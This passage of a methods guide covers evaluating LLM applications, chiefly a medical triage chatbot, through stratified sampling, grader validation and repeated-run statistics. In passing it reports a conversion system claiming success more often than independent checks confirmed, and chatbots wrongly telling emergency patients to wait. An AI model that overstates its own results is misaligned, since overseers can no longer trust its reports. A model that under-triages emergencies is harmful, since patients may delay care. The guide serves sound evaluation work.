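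The same calculation can be done by weighting individual conversations. The assessor tested 500 of the month's 196,000 ordinary conversations, so each tested conversation represents 392. The assessor also tested 500 of the 4,000 emergencies, so each of those represents 8. Statisticians call this weighting by the inverse of the inclusion probability, because the weight is 1 divided by a conversation's chance of being sampled.

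Without the weights, the comparison between the two versions comes out the wrong way round:

| Illustrative test | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answers to 500 ordinary conversations | 481 | 465 |
| Good answers to 500 emergencies | 450 | 490 |
| Raw average | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Weighted average | 96.1% | 93.1% |

Stratifying makes the overall average slightly less precise. For version A, the standard error of that average is about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a simple random sample of 1,000. But the standard error of the failure rate in emergencies is only 1.3 points, compared with nearly 7 for the random sample, which would contain about 20 emergencies.

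The result also depends on the shares, which may be wrong. An error in them can badly distort the estimate of risk while barely affecting the estimate of typical behaviour. If emergencies really made up 4% of conversations, version A's weighted average would hardly change (96.0%), but the number of people it wrongly tells to wait would double from 400 to 800 a month.

Weilnhammer and colleagues used this kind of weighting to check an automated grader. They took equal numbers of recommendations from every chatbot and every urgency level, had two people code them, and weighted the results to match the proportions in the full set. The people and the grader agreed on 81.6% of recommendations after weighting.

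Published averages are often not weighted to match the mix of cases in real use. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, six models reached an overall accuracy of 89.11%, but half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies, so a program that sent everyone to hospital would have scored 50%. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, models with a default prompt were right on every emergency, on 82.5% of cases that needed a non-urgent appointment and on only 13.4% of cases that needed no professional care. As an illustration, if 2% of users had an emergency and half needed no professional care, overall accuracy would be about 48%. If 70% needed no professional care and emergencies stayed at 2%, it would be about 34%. The perfect score on emergencies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it comes from running only two cases many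 times.

Weighting can't correct for a stratum that contains the wrong cases. If all 500 emergencies in the test are crushing chest pains and sudden strokes, the assessor learns little about emergencies that begin with subtle symptoms. A 2026 dispute about a real product showed how much this matters.

### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health guidance to the public, including how soon to see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it within days of the launch in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 clinical scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results, for a total of 60 vignettes. They tested each vignette in 16 variants, combining two options for each of four details: the patient's race,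 the patient's sex, an obstacle to getting care such as a lack of insurance, and a misleading remark such as a friend's reassurance that it was nothing serious.

The prompt required an answer of one of four letters: A for staying at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct answers. Half of the vignettes had one correct answer and half had two acceptable ones.

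The main result was that, in emergencies with only one correct triage level, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the case in 33 of 64 responses (52%), each time by choosing level C. It also recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses to non-urgent cases. It did much better on cases between these extremes, with 93.0% accuracy on those that needed a doctor within weeks and 76.9% on those that needed one within 48 hours.

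The 64 emergency responses covered only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Each scenario had two versions, with 16 variants per version. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. When Ramaswamy and colleagues later tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the main artery), ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Pooling the two sets would give a failure rate of 17%. The rate could therefore be 0%, 17% or 52%, depending on which emergencies are included, and nobody knows the mix among real users.

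In the *Peer Review File* published with the article, one reviewer pointed out that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if the variants barely change the answers. This problem, called clustered data, affects the margins of error. Some variants did change the answers, though. When the right answer was open to debate, a misleading remark raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. Another variant had an effect that testers would not have found by sampling logs. In a vignette about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal ones.

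The reviewers also questioned the realism of the prompts. One wanted evidence that the vignettes resembled what consumers write, and another suggested letting the chatbot answer freely and assigning its answers to the four levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues defended the forced letter as a "deliberate design choice". Each letter always corresponds to the same level of care, whereas readers may interpret a paragraph differently. They also needed fixed clinical wording to isolate the effect of details such as race, and they pointed out that OpenAI's health benchmark, HealthBench, also starts from situations that physicians devised. But they accepted that a forced letter may remove the hedged advice that a free answer would contain, and they adopted a reviewer's proposal to present the study as a stress test.

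They also argued that tidy vignettes probably overstate the system's performance, because real patients leave things out. Their data only partly support this. Adding laboratory results and other findings cut unnecessary referrals in non-urgent cases from 95.3% to 34.4%. In emergencies, though, ChatGPT Health did slightly worse with the fuller information (18 failures out of 32, against 15 out of 32 without it), a difference small enough to be chance. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the study did not reflect typical use and that the model receives continuous updates, according to NDTV's *ChatGPT Health Under-Assesses Emergencies, Big Study Warns Of Safety Risks*.

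Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave a more detailed reply in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they tested five general models on 17 new scenarios, which LLMs wrote under a physician's direction. Each model received patient-style messages in two conditions. In the exam-style condition, the model was given the original instructions to choose a letter, use only the information in the message, ask no questions and state its confidence. In the patient-style condition, the model received only the message and answered in its own words, and two LLMs then assigned the answer to a triage level.

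Accuracy was 63.6% in the exam-style condition and 70.1% in the patient-style one, a gain of 6.4 points before rounding. Across models, the change ranged from a gain of 14.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to a loss of 0.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a test on the asthma case, only the answer format changed, and each model ran 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to pick a letter and all 25 times when it answered in free text. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25, while both Claude models were right every time in both formats.

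Taken alone, this suggests that the exam format had produced much of the alarming result. But the scenarios were new, and the two conditions differed in several ways at once. In a later version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues added a second study that used the original 60 vignettes, without the 16 variants, on six models. An LLM rewrote the vignettes as patients' messages, and a physician compared each with its source and had eight replaced because the urgency or the content had changed. The four combinations of wording and answer format gave these accuracies:

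| | Model picks a letter | Model answers in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original clinical wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

The natural condition no longer had an advantage. Patient-style messages did best with a forced letter answer and worst with free-text answers. On the four emergency vignettes, 17% of responses under-triaged the patient with the original prompt, 21% with patient-style wording and a forced letter answer, and 50% with patient-style wording and free text.

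That last figure is almost the same as the original 52%, but every one of these free-text failures was advice to get care the same day. The graders had to count this as C because the scale has no step between "within 24 to 48 hours" and "now". In addition, 60% of the free-text answers told the patient to seek more urgent care if some further fact were true, such as a reading they could take at home. Whether such advice is a failure depends on whether the patient checks, which a test with one message cannot show.

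Neither side's headline result is a reliable estimate of performance in real use. The claim that half of emergencies go wrong rests on two scenarios, and ChatGPT Health failed only one of the reference variants of the same four vignettes. The 6.4-point gain did not carry over to the original cases. The asthma finding is better supported, because with the original prompt all eight failures across the six newer models came from the version of the asthma case without laboratory results. That is a reason for developers to write more cases in which someone is getting worse but can still speak in full sentences.

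Tests of the symptom chatbot should use the format that users will see. Before testing, the two emergency doctors who set the limits should decide how to score awkward answers, such as whether "see a doctor today, and call an ambulance if the inhaler stops working" counts as telling someone to wait. If the scoring requires a single category, running a sample of the cases in both formats will show how much the requirement changes the result.

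### What a patient says first

Both sides of the dispute gave the model the whole case in one message, and so did Weilnhammer and colleagues, whose simulated users wrote a median of 564 words. Real people seldom begin that way. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance between a patient's vague first complaint and a problem a clinician could act on the "preformulation gap". Doctors close this gap by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 outpatients, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the interview matched the final one in 66 cases.

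One of the four test cases begins with "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". In later messages the patient mentions thirst and tiredness, then a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection, and finally strange breathing, stomach pain and a plan to go to sleep. A clinician would summarise this as vomiting, abdominal pain and abnormal breathing in a person with diabetes who has missed insulin, which points directly to ketoacidosis. The patient's first message suggests food poisoning, so the patient may read advice about toast and sips of water and close the chat before mentioning the decisive facts.

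Hua and colleagues sent these scripted messages to three models, in versions close to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, with and without a short instruction. The instruction told the model to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice, correct unsafe plans, direct the person to the right level of care and provide a summary for a clinician. The first reply contained home-care advice before the patient had answered anything in 9 of 12 runs without the instruction and in none with it. The models were most likely to make this mistake when the opening message sounded harmless. In the case that opened with "chest hurt", all three listed warning signs and asked questions even without the instruction.

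With a fixed script, however, the patient reveals the diabetes on schedule even if the model never asks. So Hua and colleagues also ran two of the cases with another LLM playing the patient and answering only what the model asked, though simulated users have problems of their own. Diabetes came up before the patient announced a dangerous plan in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. The instruction made the models ask questions first, but those questions did not bring out the diabetes in time. In the other case, a sore calf that might be a blood clot, the relevant long car journey came up in all six runs.

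This is a small demonstration with one run per model and condition. It has no human nurse for comparison. It also has no cases of actual food poisoning, so a model that treated every upset stomach as an emergency would have looked safe.

CARE-Bench has 500 cases divided into 1,059 stages, and at each stage the model sees everything the patient has disclosed so far. The right action is either to ask for more information or to recommend self-care, a non-urgent appointment or urgent care. Hua, Na and Ayubcha ran 11 models on 269 stages held back for testing. When the right action was to ask for more information, the models did so only 19.0% of the time without instructions and 33.5% with a brief instruction to be safe and practical. Most often they recommended a non-urgent appointment instead.

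On the public test cases, accuracy with the instruction was 58.4% over all stages but 73.9% at the final stage, where the patient had disclosed everything. The models got every stage right in only 34.9% of cases. Early stages more often call for a question, which may explain some of the difference between the first two figures. Even so, a benchmark that used only completed cases would have missed most of the errors in deciding when to ask a question.

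The benchmark also shows that a system can fail in two directions. With the instruction, GPT-5.5 missed 9.8% of the cases that needed urgent care, but it recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases where self-care or a question would have been right. Gemini Pro did so in only 14.6% of those cases, but missed 37.3% of the urgent ones.

CARE-Bench still differs from a real conversation because each stage is a single message containing the patient's words so far. It leaves out the model's earlier replies, so the model's questions cannot influence what the patient says next. Answers were also limited to roughly 225 words, which may have affected 9.1% of them. If a long reply put its questions at the end, the limit could have cut them off.

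An assessor can combine these methods by running each emergency twice, once with a complete description and once with the facts withheld until the chatbot asks for them. Suppose version A tells 15 of 500 people to wait when it has the full description, and 50 when it has to ask. It then mostly has the medical knowledge it needs, and about 35 of the 50 failures come from questions it didn't ask. The developer should improve the chatbot's questioning rather than add more medical leaflets.

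### A checklist for realism

The following checks apply to most applications that talk with the public:

1. Record where every case came from, and start from real opening messages wherever the law and users' consent allow it.
2. Compare the test messages with real ones for length, spelling and language. If users typically write 20 words and the test patients write 500, rewrite the patients.
3. Draw cases at random within each stratum, and note the source and date of the real shares.
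4. Count distinct scenarios, not variants or repeated runs. Two emergencies in 16 versions each are still two emergencies.
5. Include early and ambiguous forms of each hazard as well as the textbook ones.
6. Add harmless lookalikes, such as real food poisoning beside ketoacidosis, so that constant alarm does not pass for safety.
7. Give some patients a wrong theory, a reassuring relative or an unsafe plan.
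8. Ask people who did not write the cases to label them, and keep a record of the cases on which they disagree.
9. When an LLM rewrites a case in plainer language, have an expert check that the facts and the urgency are the same.
10. Test through the interface that users see, with its real system prompt, and let the application answer in its usual form.
11. Withhold the decisive facts in some runs until the application asks for them.
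12. Keep part of the test set private, and write new cases after each major change to the model.

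## Scoring the answers and summarising typical behaviour

Once the application has answered the test cases, a grader decides which answers are good. The grader can be a program that looks for one exact result, an expert who follows written criteria, or another LLM. All three make mistakes that affect the reported figures, so the assessor has to measure the grader's accuracy as well as the application's.

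### Exact checks

Exact checks work when a task has one correct outcome. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses them to score customer-service tasks. An LLM plays a customer who wants, for example, to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair for the cheapest version. The agent under test talks to the customer and makes changes in the shop's database. The conversation can take any course. At the end, a program compares the database with the single correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the facts the customer needed, such as a refund amount. The check costs almost nothing to run, and repeating it gives the same result.

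An exact check can still pass a bad result. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could reach the right final state while breaking a rule, for instance by issuing a return before the customer has confirmed it. An exact check can also fail a good result. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a flight-booking task in which the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the expected one. The check marked this as a failure.

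Sometimes the answer key is wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 original airline tasks in τ-bench because earlier researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions. Accuracy rose for all the models on the remaining 26. Before trusting an exact check, an assessor should read a sample of the passes and failures. Anthropic's rule of thumb for current models is that a task that fails on every one of many attempts is more often broken than too hard.

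Scoring should also be based on the outcome rather than the application's account of it. Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, had LLMs convert code from one database system to another and compared the converted units with a real copy of the original system. Of 216 units, 108 were demonstrably correct, and the conversion system reported success more often than the independent checks confirmed.

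### Expert rubrics

Most of the symptom chatbot's answers are free text, so experts have to set the standard, usually with a rubric, a written list of criteria. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) did this thoroughly in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*. They put 150 questions about breathing and lung problems to ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 in July 2026. Beforehand, five clinicians wrote a separate rubric for each question, listing the points a complete answer needs, the warning signs it has to mention, the acceptable levels of care, and the errors that could hurt someone.

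Two respiratory physicians, who did not know which model had written which answer, scored each one from 0 to 4 for accuracy and from 0 to 3 for safety. An answer was acceptable only if it met all of these conditions:

- a score of at least 3 for accuracy and 2 for safety
- every essential warning sign
- no major error
- no recommendation of too little care

The separate safety score matters because an answer can explain asthma correctly and still tell someone with a severe attack to rest.

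The physicians first practised on 70 answers to other questions, which exposed ambiguities in the scoring manual, and the team then fixed the wording for good. Before they discussed any disagreements, their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.82 to 0.91 on the main criteria. Kappa (κ) measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

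It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

### Model graders

Having two physicians read 900 answers is expensive, and an assessor can't ask them to do it again after every change. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, gives a rough cost of $1,000 or more for people to grade a thousand answers and $10 to $50 for an LLM. But model graders are not always cheap. In the database project, Grynets and colleagues made 1,802 grader calls, which cost more than twice as much as converting the same files.

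Model graders are far better at scoring free text than older automatic scores, which count the words an answer shares with a reference text. *EvalSense* (Dejl and Pearson, 2026) showed this using notes that LLMs wrote from 120 doctor-patient conversations. An LLM rewrote the notes at three levels of damage: a rewording with the same meaning, a version with minor changes to the content, and a version with a significantly different meaning. A good score should fall as the damage increases. The average correlation between score and damage was 0.92 to 0.999 for the model graders and 0.05 to 0.32 for the word-overlap scores.

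Three levels of deliberate damage are a fairly easy test, though. The graders also disagreed about how good the notes were. With the same detailed instructions, one grader gave one model's notes an average of 0.916 and another gave them 0.640. So a model grader's score has no meaning on its own, and an assessor can't compare scores from different graders.

Model graders are also inconsistent. When Grynets and colleagues repeated items with the temperature (the setting that controls randomness in word choice) at zero, the grader changed its verdict on 16.2% of them. They also cite earlier findings that such graders are influenced by an answer's length and position and favour text from their own model. They recommend using a grader from a different model family when comparing vendors, but say their own chatbot tests don't yet do this.

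In practice an assessment needs a mixture. For the symptom chatbot it might look like this:

| What to decide | Grader |
|---|---|
| Did a reply arrive, and does it show one of the three recommendations? | Program |
| In an ordinary case, is the reply clear, complete and appropriate? | Model grader, with physicians checking a random sample |
| In an emergency, does the reply tell the person to wait? | Model grader, with a physician reading every flagged reply and a sample of the rest |
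| Could a reply with the right recommendation still mislead the person? | Physician |

### Validating a grader against human labels

Simple agreement with human experts is a poor test of a grader when bad answers are rare. If 98% of the answers are fine, a grader that approves everything agrees with the experts 98% of the time but finds none of the bad answers. Its kappa is 0. Sensitivity and specificity are more informative. Sensitivity is the share of bad answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it approves. This grader has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1.

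To measure them:

1. Take answers from the application under test and have at least two experts label them independently, without seeing the model grader's verdicts.
2. Make sure that the set contains plenty of bad answers, from stress tests if necessary. If it has only 20, a single miss changes the measured sensitivity by five percentage points.
3. Use one set of labels to improve the grader's instructions and a different set to measure its accuracy.
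4. If the experts review every flagged answer but only some of the others, weight the labels as in any stratified sample. Otherwise most of the grader's misses stay out of sight and its sensitivity looks too high.
5. Run the grader several times on the same answers and count how often its verdict changes.
6. Repeat the measurement after any change to the grader or to the application.

Agreement with experts is only part of what makes an LLM a good grader. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) lists 45 questions for people who use LLMs as graders. Few are about agreement. Others cover what the criteria miss, whose values they contain, and what harm an incorrect result could do. A grader might match the physicians perfectly on whether a reply mentions the warning signs of a heart attack. But if the warning comes in the sixth paragraph, after five about indigestion, many patients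 will never reach it, and neither the physicians' labels nor the grader's would show the problem.

### Correcting the result for the grader's errors

With the sensitivity and specificity in hand, an assessor can correct the measured rate of bad answers. The grader flags some truly bad answers and, by mistake, some acceptable ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

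Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives this derivation, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in the grader's own error rates.

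Suppose a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.995 flags 1.0% of the symptom chatbot's conversations (illustrative figures). The true rate of bad conversations is (0.010 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.005 ÷ 0.895, which is about 0.56%. In a month of 200,000 conversations, the grader would flag 2,000, of which about 1,006 would be bad and 994 would be false alarms. It would miss another 112 bad ones. Nearly half the flags are false alarms, even though the grader correctly passes 99.5% of acceptable conversations, because acceptable conversations far outnumber bad ones.

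The correction is much smaller when failures are common. If version A tells 10% of the people in an emergency test set to wait, the same grader flags 9.45%.

When failures are rare, the corrected rate of bad answers depends heavily on the grader's exact specificity. If the assessor estimated specificity from 1,000 acceptable answers and the grader wrongly flagged five, the true share of false alarms could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. At 0.2%, the corrected rate is almost 0.9%. At 1.2%, it is negative, so false alarms alone could explain every flag. With so few labels, the assessor can't tell whether the problem exists. Having experts read every flagged answer takes less work than labelling many thousands of acceptable ones. In a sample of 10,000 conversations, there would be about 100 flags, of which the experts would confirm about 50. Dividing 50 by the sensitivity of 0.90 gives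 about 56 bad answers, or 0.56% again, without using the specificity.

The correction can also make a comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines what happens when researchers measure a grader's error rates once and use them for several models. If those rates don't match the grader's actual error rates on a given model, the formula divides the mismatch by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, so a weak grader amplifies it. A one-point error in specificity shifts the corrected rate by about 1.1 points if sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.88, and by about 2.5 points if they add up to 1.4.

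The two versions of the symptom chatbot could easily cause such a mismatch. Suppose, for illustration, that the assessor measures the grader on version A's replies and finds a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98. Version B writes longer, more hedged replies, which lower the grader's specificity to 0.94. Version B actually tells 2% of people with emergencies to wait, but the grader flags 7.7%, and correcting with version A's figures reduces this only to 6.5%. Version B would then fail the 5% limit because of the grader's errors. The assessor can avoid this by validating the grader separately on each version's replies.

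### Reporting the whole distribution

An average score may not distinguish an application that is always mediocre from one that is usually excellent but sometimes terrible. On a scale from 0 to 4, a chatbot that always scores 3 has the same average as one that scores 4 three times out of four and 0 the rest of the time. Most people would prefer the second chatbot for a sore throat, but it is too unreliable to use for chest pain.

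In Xiao and colleagues' study, the median safety score was 3 out of 3 for all three models, but physicians found major safety errors in 3.3% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers, 6.0% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 10.0% of Grok 4.1's. The scores also varied with the kind of question. ChatGPT-5.5 gave acceptable answers to 96% of the low-risk questions and 78% of the high-risk ones.

Its overall figure of 88% comes from equal numbers of low-, moderate- and high-risk questions, so it describes a stress test rather than ordinary use.

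For the symptom chatbot, a table of outcomes is more useful than the two averages of 96% and 93% (illustrative figures):

| Share of all conversations | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 96.0% | 93.0% |
| Vague or incomplete answer | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| Needless advice to seek urgent care | 1.2% | 4.96% |
| Advice to wait in an emergency | 0.2% | 0.04% |

Version B's lower average comes entirely from needless referrals, and on everything else it does better.

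Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, apply the idea to a single question. They send the same request to a model many times, each time in a fresh session, group the replies that mean the same thing, and treat the shares of each group as the result. From these shares an assessor can calculate the probability of an undesirable reply or, after giving each reply a cost, the expected loss. To see whether a change in the question matters, they compare the two sets of shares with the total variation distance:

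distance = ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + … + |pₖ − qₖ|)

Here p and q are the shares of each kind of reply before and after the change. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no reply in common. In an illustrative example, the replies to a patient's message advise going to hospital in 88 runs out of 100, a same-day appointment in 9 and rest in 3. Adding "my husband says it's nothing" to the message changes these to 80, 17 and 3, so the distance is 0.08. The distance doesn't show whether a change is for the worse, but this one clearly is, because eight more people in a hundred would not be advised to go to hospital.

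### Repeating each task

LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, so one run of a test case shows only one of the answers users might receive. Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove all the variation, because rounding differences and the load on the server can still change the output.

Xiao and colleagues measured the effect by asking each model all 150 questions again in new conversations about ten days later. They counted two answers as consistent if both would lead the patient to do the same thing, even if the wording differed. ChatGPT-5.5 was consistent on 94.0% of the questions, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 89.3% and Grok 4.1 on 84.7%. Outright contradictions were rare, occurring on one, three and five questions respectively. Because they used the public websites, they could not rule out that a company had updated its model between the two rounds, so the differences may not all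 come from chance.

Checking whether repeated runs agree can help find problems, although answers can agree and still be wrong. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks that involved tools. When an agent tended to use the same tools in the same order on every run, 90.2% of its results were correct, compared with 61.2% when it did not. Comparing runs requires no answer key, so an assessor can easily do it on many tasks and give the experts the inconsistent ones first.

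The best-known summary of repeated runs is the chance of succeeding in all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Yao and colleagues introduced it in τ-bench and called it pass^k. For customer service, it estimates how often k customers with the same problem would all get the right result. An older measure, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, suits a programmer who can test several attempts and keep one that works.

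How fast the all-k figure falls as k increases depends on how the failures are spread across tasks. Suppose an application succeeds in 90% of runs. If every task has the same 10% chance of failing, independently on each run, the all-k figure for eight runs is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If one task in ten always fails and the others never do, the figure stays at 90%. The average success rate is the same in both cases, but the first application needs to be more consistent in general, while the second has a specific fault that developers can find and fix.

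Version A fails in 10% of emergencies. These failures might be random, in which case a person who asks again will probably get better advice. Or they might all involve worsening asthma attacks, in which case asking again won't help.

To estimate the all-k figure, an assessor runs each task n times, where n is at least k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for a task is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With six successes in eight runs and k = 2, that is 15 ÷ 28, or 54%. Squaring the 75% success rate gives 56%, which is slightly too high. Averaging the success rate over all tasks and then raising it to the power k is much worse, because it does not account for some tasks being harder than others.

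Tasks can vary widely in difficulty. In 2024, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of shop tasks in a single attempt and on about 25% in all eight attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have succeeded in all eight attempts on only 2% of them.

The current version of the test is much harder. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, built banking tasks for which the agent has to search about 700 documents of product details and internal rules. The software company that runs these benchmarks reports newer results in Sierra's *τ-knowledge*:

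| Banking tasks | One attempt | All of four attempts | All four if every task were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | 2.0% |

Dividing 20.6 by 37.4 in the second row shows that once GPT-5.5 has succeeded on a task, it has a 55% chance of succeeding on all of the next three attempts. Its successes are therefore concentrated on certain tasks, but it is not fully dependable even on those. More recent models score higher, with Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3% in Artificial Analysis's table for the banking tasks.

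Rabanser and colleagues used a different measure, which separates consistency from success. If an agent succeeds at a task in a share p of its runs, its consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. They ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. Accuracy improved considerably over that period, but outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

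They calculate a safety score too but keep it out of the overall reliability score, so that the average cannot hide rare catastrophes.

### How much evidence repeated answers provide

Repeated runs help to measure consistency, but they add much less evidence about average quality than new cases do. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of responses per case, and ρ (rho) is the correlation between responses to the same case. ρ is 0 if responses to the same case are no more alike than responses to different cases, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative.

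The ChatGPT Health study, for example, had 64 responses to emergencies, 16 for each of four vignettes. With an illustrative ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.8, or 13, so the 64 responses provide about as much evidence as five independent ones. More repeats would hardly have helped, because a case never counts for more than 1 ÷ ρ independent responses, however large m is. Here that limit is 1.25 per vignette, or five for all four.

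An assessor can estimate ρ from repeated runs. For a pass-or-fail score, ρ is close to the kappa between two rounds of the same questions. In Xiao and colleagues' study, that kappa was 0.78 for ChatGPT-5.5, 0.68 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.59 for Grok 4.1. With values like these, 1,000 responses give the best estimate of the average when each comes from a different case. The assessor can then measure consistency by running a separate subset of perhaps 200 cases five times each.

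### A confidence interval for typical behaviour

Suppose 950 of 1,000 randomly chosen conversations receive good answers. The estimate is 95%, but another 1,000 conversations would have given a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. If assessors repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. A reliable method for proportions is the Wilson interval:

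interval = [p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of conversations and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.95 and n = 1,000, the numerator is 0.9519 ± 0.0136 and the denominator is 1.0038, so the interval runs from 93.5% to 96.2%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), gives nearly the same result in this example but is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. One of Commey's models passed 30 tests out of 30. The simple formula would give an interval of 100% to 100% for that result, while the Wilson interval that Commey reports runs from 88.6% to 100%.

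The calculation assumes that the 1,000 conversations are independent. If they came from 200 cases run five times each and ρ were 0.7, the design effect would be 3.8, and the 1,000 conversations would give about as much information as 263 independent ones. The interval would then run from about 91.7% to 97.0%, twice as wide.

Grader errors need a separate correction. If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.995 flags 5.0% of answers as bad, the corresponding true rate is 5.03%, because the missed bad answers and the false alarms almost cancel out. The estimate of 95% therefore barely changes. The interval becomes about 12% wider, and wider still after allowing for uncertainty about the grader's accuracy, but no interval corrects for unrepresentative cases.

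### When a better prompt makes the application worse

Developers often change system prompts, and a change that sounds like an obvious improvement can harm the application. Commey tested this with two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three kinds of task with 30 cases each: extracting data in a strict format, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following detailed instructions. Commey scored every case with exact checks. Commey then added general-purpose rules to the prompt, the kind developers copy between projects.

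With the rules, Qwen's score on data extraction rose from 4 out of 30 to 22, but its score on questions about documents fell from 26 to 9. The Wilson intervals for the two document scores, 70% to 95% and 17% to 48%, do not overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the fall. A developer who had tested only extraction would have released the new prompt with confidence. Llama's score on the document questions rose slightly with the same rules, from 19 to 22, so one model's result could not have been used to predict the other's.

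The study is small. Commey wrote the prompts, the cases and the checks, ran each case once, and used models far weaker than current ones. The checks for document questions tested only for citation marks and expected words, so some of Qwen's failures may have been correct answers without a citation. Still, Grynets and colleagues saw the same pattern in a business setting. One configuration change improved classification of users' requests by 4.6 percentage points on one deployment, worsened it by 3.4 on another and had no effect on a third.

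After every change to the prompt, the model or the documents, the developer should rerun the whole test set and look at each kind of task separately. Comparing only the overall averages or only the all-k figures is risky. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) notes that the all-k measure, as an aggregate, does not show how reliability changes on individual tasks. An update that fixes five tasks and breaks five others could leave it unchanged. The paper's remedy is to run both versions repeatedly on the same tasks and compare them task by task.

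Using the same cases for both versions also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose versions A and B of the symptom chatbot answer the same 1,000 conversations, and A gets 960 right and B 930 (illustrative figures). Both fail on 25 of them, A alone fails on 15 and B alone on 45. Only the 60 conversations on which they differ affect the comparison. The standard error of the three-point difference is about 0.8 points, compared with 1.0 if each version had answered its own 1,000 conversations. The person revising B's prompt can also read the 45 conversations that only B got wrong.

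## Forecasting behaviour by replaying real conversations

A developer whose application is already in use can test a new version on the conversations people had with the old one. OpenAI has done this on a large scale and compared its forecasts with what its models did after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call the method deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. It estimates how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, so it mainly concerns typical behaviour. It helps with risk only when the harmful behaviour is common enough to turn up in a sample, which excludes failures that happen once in millions of conversations.

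### The five steps

1. *Sample conversation openings.* The developer draws users' messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message and deletes the rest. Williams and colleagues call the part that remains a prefix.
2. *Regenerate the next reply.* The new model answers the chosen message in an imitation of the live environment.
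3. *Audit the replies.* An automated search looks for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer was not yet tracking.
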